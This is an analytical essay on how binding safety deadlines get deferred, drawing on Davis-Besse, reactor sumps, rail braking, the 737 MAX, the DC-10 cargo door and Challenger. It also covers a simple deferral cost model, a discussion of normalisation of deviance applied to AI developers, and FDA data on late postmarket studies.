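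The NRC (2013) approved the restart on 17 December, 18 months after it issued the full checklist. Its inspectors had reviewed over 450 action items and spent more than 23,000 hours on the case, more than eleven times the 2,018 hours that a year of routine inspection took before the 2026 cuts. Few regulators could do this much work for many facilities at once.

On the day it approved the restart, the NRC confirmed the remaining work in a new letter. The plant returned to normal oversight in March 2015, but eight of the actions were still open in early 2016. They included resolving any deficiencies in two beams inside the containment building and establishing what the plant's equipment was designed to do, which inspectors had identified as a problem in 2013.

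The company never finished those eight actions as written. It decided to shut down the plant permanently and asked the NRC in October 2016 to close the actions. The agency did so in April 2017, after the company had supplied more information. According to NRC's *Closure of Confirmatory Action Letter Commitments* (2017), three of the actions, including those on the beams, no longer mattered because there was no fuel in the reactor. The other five were replaced by a narrower commitment, with a deadline of 29 December 2017, that covered only the spent fuel pool and its supporting equipment.

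## How binding deadlines have been put off

Fort Calhoun's owner avoided the last repairs by closing the plant. Other companies have kept operating past a safety deadline with permission from the body that could enforce it.

| Deadline | First date | What happened | Protection in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the reactor lid at Davis-Besse | 31 December 2001 | The NRC accepted 16 February 2002 | Slightly cooler water, extra operator training, less maintenance on backup systems |
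| Stop debris from clogging reactor sumps | 31 December 2007 | The NRC closed the issue in July 2019 | Emergency procedures and other precautions at each plant |
| Install automatic braking on US railways | 31 December 2015 | Congress allowed until 2018, and in part 2020 | New schedules and progress reports |
| Fit modern cockpit alerts to new Boeing 737 MAX versions | 27 December 2022 | Congress lifted the requirement | Other safety changes, due later |

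### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse is a nuclear plant with one reactor, on Lake Erie in Ohio. The reactor vessel has a steel lid about 6 inches thick, and 69 nozzles pass through it, most of them holding the machinery that moves the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but corrodes ordinary steel, so a thin layer of stainless steel lines the underside of the lid.

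In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles like these. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside the reactor could shoot the nozzle out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. On 3 August the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 American reactors of this general type. The agency asked operators of the 12 reactors at highest risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The NRC's inspector general later reconstructed what followed in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002).

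NRC staff allowed five months because an operator has to shut the reactor down to inspect the nozzles, and few teams had the right equipment. By November, ten of the 12 had inspected or agreed to do so in time. An eleventh, D.C. Cook 2 in Michigan, got 19 more days because it had already been shut for part of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown on 30 March 2002.

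The evidence against waiting was strong. Davis-Besse was one of seven reactors from the same manufacturer, and the other six had all turned out to have cracks. FirstEnergy's own analysis suggested that one to nine nozzles were leaking.

The plant's licence already set a much shorter deadline. It allowed no leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, and gave the company 30 hours to shut down completely after identifying one. But nobody could confirm a leak without shutting the reactor down to look. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's audit office, describes this as a Catch-22.

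The NRC did not legally need such proof. It may order a shutdown when it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant is safe, and its staff drafted an order on that basis. The agency's lawyers did not object, and the draft reached the commissioners on 21 November. FirstEnergy's president told investigators that the company would have shut down by the end of the year without an order if NRC staff had telephoned to say they remained unconvinced.

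On about 27 November, the NRC called FirstEnergy to ask whether it could offer anything that would make the order unnecessary. The company sent a list that afternoon. It offered to shut down on 16 February, the earliest date by which it could get new fuel. Until then it would lower the water temperature from 605°F to 598°F, do less maintenance on backup safety systems, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed.

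Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met the next day to consider the offer. When a manager asked whether to accept it or issue the order, three people voted for the order. The manager then asked whether a nozzle failure or another serious event was likely before 16 February. Everyone agreed that it was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order. The draft order had rested on FirstEnergy's failure to show that the plant was safe, but the second question reversed the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted a shutdown had to believe an accident was likely within weeks.

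The NRC kept no record of the meeting and took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons for allowing the delay. One official told GAO that the company's measures were "window dressing", since lowering the temperature by seven degrees for seven weeks would hardly slow a crack. Staff thought the dedicated operator would help, but after agreeing to the delay they learned that FirstEnergy planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

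The NRC's written explanation put the added probability of core damage over the extra weeks at about 1 in 200,000, ten times the agency's guideline for relaxing technical specifications. This estimate left out corrosion. NRC officials told GAO they had not used this figure, but GAO found no other in the records.

FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002 and found 24 cracks in five nozzles. As NRC staff had predicted, none of the cracks was about to eject a nozzle. In early March, workers repairing one of the nozzles found a cavity beside it, about 5 inches long and almost as wide. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the full thickness of the steel. Only the stainless steel lining, less than half an inch thick, held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

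The NRC (2004) later estimated that the reactor had a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage in the year before the discovery. That is more than a hundred times the yearly rate underlying the 2001 estimate, although the later figure also includes the risk from defects in the plant's pumps and emergency sump.

The inspector general concluded that the NRC had granted the extension "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The company had told senior NRC officials about those costs, and one of the agency's performance goals was to reduce unnecessary regulatory burden. The commissioners unanimously rejected the finding. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that staff had agreed to the delay only after concluding that it was safe, and that the bulletin had always allowed later inspections. Meserve called it "Monday-morning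 quarterbacking" to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody had known about. GAO could not settle the dispute because the NRC had not documented its reasons.

The commissioners were right that the staff had judged the cracks well, but the staff had weighed the delay only against the fault they expected. An inspection can also reveal faults that nobody is looking for. The corrosion had probably been developing for several years, so the extra weeks are unlikely to have caused much of it, but they did keep a badly damaged reactor running for longer.

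Some of the damage resulted from earlier delays that no deadline governed. According to GAO, FirstEnergy had spent more than a decade putting off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. The restart schedule had also limited how much boric acid workers could clean off during refuelling shutdowns.

The NRC had also relied on false information. In a 2006 agreement to avoid prosecution, FirstEnergy admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC to get the delay. The company paid $28 million, which reflected the revenue it had gained by misleading the NRC and postponing the inspection, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). The NRC had already fined it $5.45 million, and Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006)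 reports that the company could not legally pass either sum on to electricity customers. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the repairs cost far more than both penalties, at $600 million according to the Associated Press' *$600M Damage to Ohio Nuclear Reactor* (2004).

### Clogged sumps

Much of the industry shared the sump defect at Davis-Besse. If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, emergency pumps first draw water from a storage tank and then recycle the spilled water from a sump in the basement. The jet from the broken pipe would tear insulation and paint off nearby surfaces, and the debris could clog the screens that protect the pumps.

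The NRC had known of the problem since 1979 and thought it had resolved the matter in 1985, according to *Issue 191*, the NRC's history of the case. New research reopened the question in the 1990s. In 2003 the NRC asked operators either to confirm that they met the cooling rules or to describe their interim measures, and every operator of an affected reactor type offered interim measures. In 2004 the NRC asked for a repair schedule that would finish by 31 December 2007.

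Operators fitted larger strainers, but the problem grew as they worked on it. Tests in 2005 showed that chemicals in the water could form solids that also block a strainer. Fine fibres could pass through the strainers and collect in the reactor core. An NRC schedule updated after the 2007 date listed the issue's closure as "TBD".

In 2010 the industry asked the NRC to close the issue, arguing that operators would probably notice a leak before a big pipe broke. NRC staff refused. Two years later, the commissioners approved three ways to close it (Vietti-Cook, 2012, *Staff Requirements*). A plant could use approved methods to show that less than 15 grams of fibre per fuel assembly would reach the core. Alternatively, it could take more time for tests or risk calculations while keeping extra precautions in place, or deal with the strainers and the core separately.

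There was a reasonable case for flexibility. Holding every plant to the approved methods would have closed the issue soonest, within about two refuelling shutdowns, but the NRC expected that about 15 reactors would then have to replace or modify large amounts of insulation, exposing workers to significant radiation. The size of that exposure was uncertain. The NRC's *Estimating the Dose for Generic Safety Issue-191 Insulation Removal* notes that the industry's estimates differed significantly from the doses recorded in similar past work.

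The NRC closed the general issue in July 2019, more than 11 years after the original deadline, because every affected plant had larger strainers. The question of fibres in the core was still open at many plants. The NRC also excused some plants that were due to close. It sent a letter excusing Palisades, in Michigan, in February 2017, when the owner planned to shut the plant in October 2018. Seven months after the letter, the owner announced that the plant would run until 2022.

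No accident has tested the sumps, so the delay added years of risk but caused no visible harm. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC, objected in *Glass Half Full?* that the safety questions were still unanswered at half of the affected reactors.

### Automatic braking on the railways

In 2008, Congress passed a law giving railways until the end of 2015 to install positive train control, which automatically stops a train that is going too fast or about to enter the wrong track. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) found that 20 of the 29 railways it reviewed expected to finish one to five years late.

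In May 2015, an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people and injuring more than 200. Safety experts said positive train control would have prevented the derailment, according to Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension*. The crash stalled a bill to extend the deadline for installing the system, but the delay lasted only a few months. Railways warned that without more time they would probably have to stop traffic on major routes, according to METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015). The Obama administration also considered the deadline unworkable and asked for an extension.

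Congress granted the extension in October 2015, as part of a law that kept federal transport funding going for three more weeks. Railways had until the end of 2018, and could request up to two more years if by then they had installed the equipment, secured the radio spectrum and trained their staff, leaving mainly testing and activation. The Federal Railroad Administration had to approve the request of any railway that met these conditions.

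By early 2018, positive train control was working on 45% of track owned by freight railways and 24% of track owned by passenger railways, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Train crashes in Washington State and South Carolina had by then killed a total of five people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, said the system could have prevented both crashes.

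That September, only eight of the 40 railways still covered by the law expected to finish without a further extension, according to Route Fifty's *Decade-Old Rail Safety Measure Will Take Longer to Implement* (2018). Nine commuter railways were at risk of not qualifying for one. GAO (2018) could not tell how the regulator would treat railways that missed the date without permission.

The railways completed the system at the end of 2020, five years after the original deadline. The second extension worked better than the first, probably because it depended on finished work that the regulator could check.

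### Cockpit alerts on the 737 MAX

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft in 2020. In both crashes, a false reading from a sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow triggered software that pushed the nose down. The false reading also set off several cockpit alerts at once. The new law barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from certifying new airliners after 27 December 2022 unless they had an alerting system that ranks warnings and helps pilots decide what to deal with first.

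The MAX has an older system. The deadline did not affect the versions already flying, but Boeing had expected to certify the smaller MAX 7 and the larger MAX 10 in time and failed to. The FAA could not waive the requirement, so Boeing turned to Congress, arguing that pilots who switch between versions of the MAX are safer if every version has the same alerts. Its chief executive also said the company might cancel the MAX 10. Relatives of people killed in the crashes asked Congress to keep the deadline.

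Congress lifted the requirement for the two versions in a government spending law at the end of December 2022. In exchange, it required the whole MAX fleet to have an additional source of data on the wing's angle and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. New aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, and older aircraft starting three years after. Any delay in certifying the MAX 10 therefore delays the safety changes to aircraft that already carry passengers.

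Boeing's argument about consistency has some merit, since a pilot who expects one set of alerts may misread another. But keeping the alerts consistent means that new aircraft, which may fly for decades, will have an alerting system that Congress had judged inadequate for new designs.

### Why the dates moved

In all four cases, the organisations that wanted more time supplied much of the evidence for granting it. FirstEnergy had inspected its own reactor lid, and the railways knew best how far behind they were. The NRC challenged the industry's claims about sumps, but it had its own staff and test results to draw on. In November 2001, FirstEnergy took about a day to make an offer and the NRC took about a day to accept it, which left little time to check anything.

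Enforcing the deadlines would also have hurt people outside the companies. FirstEnergy warned that Ohio's winter electricity supply would be tighter, and the railways warned that routes would close. Cancelling the MAX 10 would have affected airlines and workers. When outsiders cannot tolerate the safe fallback, such as a shutdown, the company gains bargaining power, and it gains more if most of its industry is also late.

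The dates were hard to defend. When the commissioners' advisers asked why Davis-Besse would be less safe on 5 January than on 31 December, NRC staff had no good answer. Any fixed deadline is partly arbitrary, including the 72 hours allowed for fixing a diesel generator. But the licence sets that limit, so nobody has to justify it again each time a generator fails.

Some of the delays were sensible. An NRC engineer believed that only two sets of suitable inspection equipment existed in the country, so Davis-Besse might have stood idle for six weeks waiting for one. Inspecting the reactor lid outside a refuelling shutdown would also have exposed workers to more radiation. No railway could have installed a complete braking system in the last months of 2015. In return for the extra time, Congress got finished equipment from the railways by 2018 and, in the case of the MAX, a promise of changes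 to the aircraft. At Davis-Besse, the NRC got an earlier shutdown than FirstEnergy wanted and several precautions whose value it had not analysed.

### Changes at the NRC since 2025

A May 2025 White House executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, put the NRC itself under deadlines. The agency has 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. Caps on the fees the NRC can charge enforce these limits, and the countdown should pause only if the applicant is at fault. According to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, an earlier order let the White House budget office oversee the agency's rule-making.

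The May order also directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and remove unnecessary burdens from its oversight of operating reactors. The 2026 cuts in inspection hours, the new thresholds for minor failings and the proposed alternative to Appendix B followed. When government funding lapsed, the agency kept working on the order alongside critical health and safety tasks, according to a notice on its website.

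Completion times in existing licences remain in force unless the NRC amends them. The inspection cuts matter more for defects that have no fixed deadline. The cuts could also make it harder to catch a company that gives the NRC false information, as FirstEnergy did.

Supporters of the changes argue that excessive caution also does harm. The order states that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and that the agency guards against remote risks without counting what the country loses when plants are not built.

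Critics say the nuclear regulator is losing its independence just as AI companies become powerful new customers for nuclear power. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) estimate that AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about 1 gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to build. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that this mismatch between demand and supply is pushing governments to weaken established safety principles, including the rule that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. They also warn of conflicts of interest when AI companies invest in the firms that will supply their power.

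Much of this argument concerns new reactors. At existing plants, the pressure would come from the rising value of each day of operation. In January 2026, Nuclear News reported that Meta had announced 20-year agreements to buy more than 2,600 megawatts from Vistra, which now owns Davis-Besse. Contracts like these give an owner steady income to spend on maintenance, but they can also make an unplanned shutdown more expensive. The cost of a shutdown was FirstEnergy's main reason for wanting to wait in 2001, and the NRC's staff already had a goal of reducing unnecessary burden when they considered its request.

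## Why promises that nobody can check tend to slip

FirstEnergy, the railways and Boeing all had to ask for more time. McDonnell Douglas did not, because in 1972 the FAA accepted its promise to repair a dangerous cargo door on its DC-10 airliner and set no legal deadline.

### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 with 67 people on board was climbing over Windsor, Ontario, when its rear cargo door blew off. Air rushed out of the hold, and the higher pressure in the cabin pushed part of the floor down onto the cables that controlled the tail. The pilots landed in Detroit with a jammed rudder, and eleven people had minor injuries.

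An electric motor closed the door's four latches. A worker then pulled down a handle, which slid a locking pin behind each latch, shut a small vent and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins should have blocked the handle, but the mechanism could bend. The worker in Detroit had pushed the handle shut with a knee. In tests after the accident, a force of about 120 pounds closed it with the pins out of place, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973).

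A DC-10 door had already blown off during a test in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. Thirteen days before the Windsor accident, McDonnell Douglas recommended thicker wiring for the latch motor because three airlines had reported that the motor sometimes failed. The work was optional, and American Airlines had not done it.

The FAA could order a repair through an airworthiness directive, which has the force of law and sets a date after which an unrepaired aircraft may not fly. A service bulletin comes from the manufacturer and carries much less weight. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) recounts that the FAA's western office had started preparing a directive when the agency's head, John Shaffer, intervened. Shaffer telephoned the president of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division, and they agreed to rely on bulletins. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Safety*, a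 1976 television programme, Shaffer recalled agreeing that every aircraft would be repaired by that Friday evening.

The company gave no official reason for opposing a directive, but it was competing with Lockheed to sell a similar aircraft. Directives are public, and the encyclopedia article *DC-10 Case* argues that issuing one would have given Lockheed an advantage.

The repair was small. McDonnell Douglas' *Service Bulletin 52-37* (1972) told airlines to adjust the pins and fit a support plate that would stop workers from forcing the handle. The job took about 11 hours of labour and three and a half hours on the ground, and the parts were free to airlines that ordered within 90 days. The company listed compliance as "Recommended".

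On 6 July the NTSB asked the FAA to require a lock that nobody could force. Shaffer replied the next day that airlines "will incorporate" two other bulletins within 300 hours, but he had not ordered them to do so, and neither bulletin included the plate.

The FAA later said that many airlines did the work anyway. But several aircraft still lacked it eight months after the bulletin, according to congressional records cited in Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery*.

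Another DC-10 was still at the factory, where McDonnell Douglas was responsible for fitting the plate before delivery. Three inspectors signed records showing the work as complete. On 3 March 1974, this aircraft left Paris for London on a full Turkish Airlines flight. The rear door blew off at about 11,000 feet, the floor collapsed, and all 346 people on board died. Investigators recovered the door and found no plate. The division's new president admitted that the company had not made the modification and told Time that it could not yet explain why.

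Within four days of the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to make the 1972 repairs "prior to further flight". FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas DC-10 Series Airplanes* (1975), an amended version of the order, also set a deadline of 1 July 1974 for fitting a redesigned lock. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) describes the order as the FAA's first mandatory action on the door. FAA inspectors began checking the aircraft as well.

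A directive in 1972 might not have saved the Turkish aircraft. The FAA points out that the aircraft's records already showed the repair as done, so an airline that checked them would have found nothing left to do unless someone also looked inside the door.

### When deferring a repair pays

Suppose a company knows of a safety defect and has to choose each week between repairing it and keeping its product on schedule. In a simple model, the company gains by deferring the repair for a week if

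D > hL + qP

Here D is the value of keeping the schedule that week, h is the chance of an accident during the week, and L is the loss the company itself would bear. The chance that someone detects the missed deadline is q, and P is the penalty for missing it.

For example, if D is $20 million, h is 0.1% and L is $5 billion, the expected loss from an accident, hL, is $5 million a week.

| Chance of detection (q) | Penalty (P) | Expected cost of waiting (hL + qP) | Decision |
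|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | $5 million | Defer |
| 10% | $30 million | $8 million | Defer |
| 90% | $30 million | $32 million | Repair |
| 10% | $200 million | $25 million | Repair |

With a 90% chance of detection, any penalty above about $17 million is enough, but with a 10% chance it has to exceed $150 million. If nobody checks, the size of the penalty makes no difference.

The company's loss from an accident can be much smaller than the total harm. If the accident would also cost other people $45 billion, the full expected loss is $50 million a week, well above the $20 million at stake in the schedule. That harm doesn't change the company's calculation unless the company has to pay for it.

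If nothing changes, the company faces the same choice the following week and defers the fix again. A weekly risk of 0.1% looks negligible, but the chance of at least one accident is about 5% over a year (1 − 0.999⁵²) and almost 10% over two.

Whether deferring a repair hurts the company depends on what the repair would cost later. If staying on schedule earns an extra $20 million every week, a year of deferral brings in about $1 billion against an expected accident loss of about $250 million. The company would not want a deadline in that case, and only outsiders would benefit from one. But if the repair causes a single delay that costs $20 million whenever it is done, deferring only postpones that cost, and expected accident losses reach $20 million after four weeks. Managers may still defer each time because they expect next week to be quieter, so the company would be better off with a deadline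 it could not move.

### Four explanations for the delay

Few managers know h, and fewer write the calculation down. Researchers in economics, management and sociology have described several ways organisations put off work they meant to do.

One reason such promises slip is time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a plan can be the best one when a government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a government that wants to keep people off a flood plain might announce that it will never build flood defences there. Once people have built houses, however, defending them may be better than letting them flood. People foresee this, so they build there despite the announcement.

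A promise to repair something has the same weakness if the company gets most of the benefit on the day it makes the promise. McDonnell Douglas's promise immediately removed the threat of a directive, but the company still had to do the work it had promised. One remedy is to give the later decision to someone who isn't tempted to break the promise.

Kydland and Prescott's argument is mathematical and concerns economic policy, not safety. Some later evidence supports the remedy. The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that inflation was lower in rich countries whose central banks were more independent of politicians. This was only a correlation, and it may have arisen because voters in those countries disliked inflation more.

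In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained that when an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks, stronger rewards for those tasks can draw effort away from the rest. Their example was a teacher who spends less time encouraging curiosity because the teacher's pay depends on test scores.

A launch date is easier to measure than the thoroughness of a repair, so an engineer with a spare day will usually get more credit for spending it on the launch. A badly designed repair deadline could also discourage thorough work, because staff have a reason to skimp on finding the cause if managers measure only whether they closed the repair on time. A signed record for a missing plate would be an extreme example, although Bruce Page, a reporter who co-wrote a book on the Paris crash, could not establish how the false records came about.

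This theory is also a mathematical model, and its result holds only if the tasks compete for the same time or attention. A repair that also makes the product work better is less likely to be neglected.

Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, management researchers at MIT, described a "capability trap", in which cutting maintenance to meet a target makes later targets harder to meet. Suppose two of a team's ten engineers do maintenance. If their manager moves both to product work, output immediately rises by a quarter. But if each month without maintenance creates enough faults to occupy one more engineer, output returns to its old level after two months and is lower after three. The manager, who remembers the early gain, may conclude that the staff have become lazy and press them harder. In the deferral model, the accident risk h grows while the team falls further behind, which raises D.

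Repenning and Sterman drew on case studies of manufacturing and product development, including two improvement programmes at an American carmaker. These studies followed the process inside real organisations, so they are closer to the problem of repairs than the economists' models are. But they mostly concern productivity, and they do not show how often companies fall into the trap.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan drew her explanation from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas, and engineers had repeatedly found them damaged by gas after flights. In July 1985, after discovering that a main seal had failed on an earlier mission, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had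 imposed such constraints and then regularly waived them. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the official who headed the flight readiness review did not know about the constraints or the waivers, and that the review papers did not mention them.

On 28 January 1986, NASA launched Challenger in cold weather, although engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against it the night before. A booster joint failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

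The launch constraint had several parts of a binding deadline, including a recorded defect and a safe state (the shuttle on the ground). But a manager under pressure to keep the boosters on schedule could lift it himself, and he left little trace when he did.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) calls the underlying process the normalisation of deviance. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged O-rings, the damage seemed more acceptable, until engineers and managers treated it as normal. In the deferral model, their estimate of h fell while the real risk did not.

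A run of safe flights is weaker evidence than it seems. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle mission. Even if each mission had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance of completing the first 24 without one.

Vaughan concluded from NASA's documents and interviews with the people involved that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident judged them more harshly. It wrote that NASA and Thiokol managers first failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the commission's view was that managers knew of the hazard or should have known.

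The two accounts suggest different remedies. A heavier penalty may deter a manager who knows the risk and takes it anyway, but it has little effect on one who sees no risk. Taking away the project manager's power to grant waivers could have helped in both cases, because Mulloy would have had to explain the damaged seals to someone outside the project.

### Promises kept without a check

Organisations keep many promises that nobody checks. Many airlines modified their DC-10s without being ordered to, and the NRC's 1998 audit of nuclear plants' voluntary commitments was largely reassuring.

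A company that will need people's trust again has a reason to keep its word. But reputation works only if outsiders eventually learn of a broken promise, either because someone detects the missed repair or there is an accident. Reputation can also work against safety. McDonnell Douglas had such a good name that, according to Time, industry executives found it inconceivable that the company would cut corners on the DC-10. A public directive would have damaged that name immediately, while the bulletins attracted little attention.

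Liability raises L, the company's own loss from an accident. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Page suggested that American airlines might owe their good safety records to the ferocity of compensation claims. Chuck Miller, a former head of aviation safety at the NTSB, argued on the same programme that safety and profit conflict only in the short term. Both arguments are plausible for airlines, because everyone notices a crash and investigators can usually find the cause. In the example above, however, L would have to exceed $20 billion for the risk of an accident alone to justify the repair. Few companies could pay that much, and a company's losses cannot far exceed what it is worth.

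Staff may also insist on a repair because they believe it is right, or tell outsiders if their managers refuse. Dan Applegate was a senior engineer at Convair, the subcontractor for the DC-10's cargo doors. Two weeks after the Windsor accident, he wrote a memo warning Convair's managers that the planned fixes were inadequate. Under its contract, Convair would have had to pay for changes if it objected to the design so late, and the managers did not pass the warning on. Applegate and the Thiokol engineers spoke up, but other people controlled the decisions.

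These examples are a biased sample because they come from disasters. Nobody holds an inquiry into a promise that a company kept, or into one that it broke without consequences. Investigators find schedule pressure before many accidents, but they would probably find it in most successful projects too. The case studies can show how a repair slipped and which safeguard was missing, but not how often unchecked promises slip. To measure that, researchers would have to compare how often companies keep checked and unchecked promises about similar defects.

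### Normalisation of deviance in AI companies

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's theory to frontier developers. They identify four mechanisms in the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes:

- production pressure, which shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to wait;
- false assurance from earlier successes;
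- "structural secrecy", when the division of work keeps warnings from the people who could act on them;
- the erosion of independent oversight.

They argue that all four now operate together in AI companies, so a company could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster.

Barkett and colleagues make their strongest case on oversight. Developers write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide what follows from the results, and anyone can confirm much of this from published documents. The claim about production pressure has less evidence to support it. They cite four works for the statement that people who urge caution inside AI companies now carry the burden of proof, but three of these date from 2018 or earlier, before any of the companies had a chatbot to launch. Their evidence for structural secrecy comes partly from public statements by safety researchers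 who resigned. Those researchers saw the companies from the inside, but satisfied colleagues had less reason to speak publicly.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, from healthcare to rail. But the review was designed to examine research on normalisation of deviance, so it provides little evidence about organisations where the process never developed.

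They also acknowledge the limits of the AI evidence, writing that "consistency is not proof". Companies that are learning under difficult conditions could equally have resignations and revise their safety policies. Some decisions also point the other way, such as OpenAI scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Barkett and colleagues doubt that new rules alone would help, because people can drift into unsafe practices while still following rules. They would give the power to stop a release to people outside the chain of command responsible for shipping it, and require positive evidence of safety before each stage. A binding repair deadline can do much the same for a known defect if someone independent checks the repair. If the check is only a formality, the deadline is open to the same doubt as any other rule.

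One proposed way to distinguish drift from learning is to track how developers revise their safety policies. Revisions that follow competitors' moves would suggest drift, while those that follow new safety findings would suggest learning. The test is practical because the revisions are public, but a major model release can bring a competitive threat and new safety findings in the same week, making it hard to tell which prompted a revision. A developer could also leave a strict policy unchanged and still neglect its repairs. A more direct test would record each promised repair, its due date and whether anyone outside the company could check it, then compare the completion dates with the company's launches.

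## Whether enforceable deadlines are met more often: aircraft, medicines and software

Regulators and security researchers already track whether deadlines are met for medicines and for fixing software flaws. Their records cover thousands of deadlines, some with penalties and some without, and the evidence on whether those with penalties are met more often is mixed. Aviation has stricter deadlines than either field, but there is little to compare them with.

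### Aircraft

The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or part that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design.

A directive's deadline can be a date, a number of flight hours or a number of flight cycles (a cycle is one take-off and landing). The best unit depends on how the defect grows. Corrosion advances even while an aircraft is parked, so a date suits it. A crack in the fuselage grows each time the cabin is pressurised, so cycles are a better measure. A directive can also combine units. Under a limit of 500 flight hours or six months, whichever came first, an airline flying the aircraft ten hours a day would have 50 days, while an owner flying two hours a week would have six months.

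An operator who misses the deadline breaks the law again on every flight, according to eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002). An aircraft that makes four flights a day would accumulate 28 violations in a week. The operator therefore still has a reason to hurry after the deadline, which a single fine for missing it would not provide.

Anyone may propose a different repair or a later deadline that provides "an acceptable level of safety". The request normally goes to the operator's assigned FAA inspector, who can comment on it, but only the manager of the office named in the directive can approve it. The FAA can also let an operator fly an unrepaired aircraft to a workshop, adding conditions if necessary, but can refuse if the flight would be unsafe.

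Later maintenance can undo a repair. The FAA's advisory circular *AC 39-9* suggests that operators check the aircraft itself as well as its records, and keep checking the repairs that routine work is most likely to disturb. According to an FAA notice, some members of a working group questioned how far an operator must keep an aircraft in the condition that a directive required.

The closest comparison for airworthiness directives is with manufacturers' voluntary service bulletins, such as those issued for the DC-10, which some aircraft never had carried out. But directives cover only unsafe conditions, so the repairs they require tend to be more serious, and airlines might have done many of them quickly anyway.

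### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a drug while some questions about it remain, such as whether it has a rare side effect or what dose is safe for a child. The FDA can legally require the company to study some of these questions after approval. The company may also agree in writing to do studies that no law requires. Both kinds of study are safety work that a company owes on a product it is already selling, though neither is a repair.

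According to FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, 30% of open studies that companies were legally required to do were off schedule on 30 September 2024, compared with 20% of those they had agreed to do. A study is off schedule if the company has missed a milestone or ended it early. These figures suggest that legal force is not the only thing that affects whether companies keep to schedule.

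The FDA's counts also allow a comparison between the laws behind the required studies.

| Reason for the study | Open studies | Off schedule | Share off schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required, to confirm the benefit of a drug approved early | 113 | 19 | 17% |
| Required, to investigate a serious safety risk | 885 | 218 | 25% |
| Required, to test the drug in children | 620 | 252 | 41% |
| Required, for drugs approved on animal evidence | 18 | 0 | 0% |
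| Agreed by the company | 386 | 79 | 20% |

Studies in children make up more than half of the late required studies and carry the weakest penalty. The FDA can fine a company that neglects a required safety study in adults, but McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025) noted in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* that the law prohibited such fines for studies in children. The FDA has a stronger threat for drugs approved early, because it can withdraw the approval if the company doesn't pursue the confirming study diligently.

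Among the three main kinds of required study, the share running late falls as the penalty gets heavier. The agreed studies don't fit this pattern, since they carry no comparable penalty but are late less often than most required ones. Differences between the studies themselves probably explain much of the variation in lateness. Companies can decline to agree to a study that looks difficult, but the FDA can insist on one. Children's studies are also hard to carry out, and researchers may have to wait for safety results in adults before starting.

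The 41% figure understates the delay in children's studies, because when the FDA extends the deadline for such a study, it treats the new date as the original and counts the study as on schedule again. For other studies, the FDA still measures progress against the first schedule, even if it has accepted that they need more time.
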